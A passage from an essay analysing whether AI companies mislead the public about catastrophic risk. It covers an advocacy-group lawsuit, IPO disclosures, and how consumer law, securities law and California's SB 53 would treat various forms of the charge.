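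Wehner (2026) reports in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* that OpenAI confidentially submitted a draft filing for a public offering to the SEC in June 2026 and said it hadn't decided when to sell shares. OpenAI seems not to have published a version since. Google and Meta went public long before anyone was asking them about superintelligence, so their comparable documents are annual reports.

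### A lawsuit that believes the warnings

On 12 November four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The groups want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the groups begin by agreeing with the companies about the danger, writing, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." They call the companies frank, quote Amodei's 25 percent, and cite Mark Zuckerberg of Meta on the need to make sure "humanity maintains control over superintelligence". They then argue that the companies must stop because they have no realistic plan to prevent the harm.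 On this argument, the warnings show that the companies knew the danger of what they were doing.

The groups also quote the insurance disclosure in Anthropic's registration statement. Anthropic made it to protect itself from shareholders, and within days its opponents were using it to argue that the company should be shut out of its main business. If the suit succeeds, lawyers at every AI company will have a reason to advise executives to say less. The public would then hear fewer warnings, and probably fewer admissions that nobody has a plan.

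### Which versions of the charge pass

Critics make several different accusations under the heading of tractability washing, and the tests separate them.

| What the company does | Lying or misleading? | Consumer law | Securities law | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An executive states a much lower risk than they believe | A lie | Possible if it helps to sell a product | Strong case if it matters to investors | Strong case if it is about the company's own models |
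| The company says its safeguards are adequate and leaves out tests showing they aren't | Misleading, and paltering if deliberate | Strong case | Strong case | Strong case |
| The company says it is "building responsibly" and leaves out that it has no plan for superintelligence | Misleading if people take it to have good grounds for confidence | Weak, since customers buy current models | Weak if its prospectus admits the doubts | Arguable |
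| The company warns of catastrophe, keeps building and offers no reassurance in words | No implicature, though people may draw a false conclusion | Very weak | Very weak | Very weak |

Nobody has produced good evidence that a company has done what the first two rows describe on the subject of extinction. The third row best fits most of the published criticism of Anthropic, and it meets the philosophers' test for misleading more easily than any legal test. The last row is the purest form of the charge. It can describe a real misunderstanding, but the law barely covers it, because the company has made no statement that its silence turns into a half-truth.

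Even in the third row, "responsibly" is probably too vague for a court to find misleading. Judges call such words puffery, meaning praise so general that no reasonable buyer would rely on it, though the listener in Grice's theory does rely on it.

In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement isn't a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. But it also held that an opinion can mislead if the company leaves out facts about how it formed the opinion. For example, a company that writes "we believe our conduct is lawful" without consulting a lawyer may be liable, because investors would assume it had consulted one. If Amodei's claim that "our odds are good" had appeared in the prospectus, investors could have asked what analysis lay behind it. But he made the claim in an essay on his own website nine months before the prospectus,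 and section 11 doesn't apply there.

A forecast is even harder to prove wrong, partly because a catastrophe might leave no one to judge it. The absence of a catastrophe is also weak evidence. Suppose a company puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent when a careful analyst would have said 25 percent, and no catastrophe happens. That outcome had a 95 percent chance on the company's figure and 75 percent on the analyst's, so a judge who began by thinking the two figures equally likely to be right should now favour the company's by only 56 to 44.

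The penalties also differ greatly. Anthropic (2026) announced on 18 November that 980 million shares were going on sale at $83 each, about $81 billion in total. If the price halved because of a material omission in the registration statement, the buyers could in principle claim about $41 billion, less any part of the fall that Anthropic could show had another cause. Under SB 53, a misleading statement to the public about catastrophic risk would cost Anthropic at most $1 million, or about eight minutes of revenue at the $16.8 billion a quarter that Mowshowitz reports.
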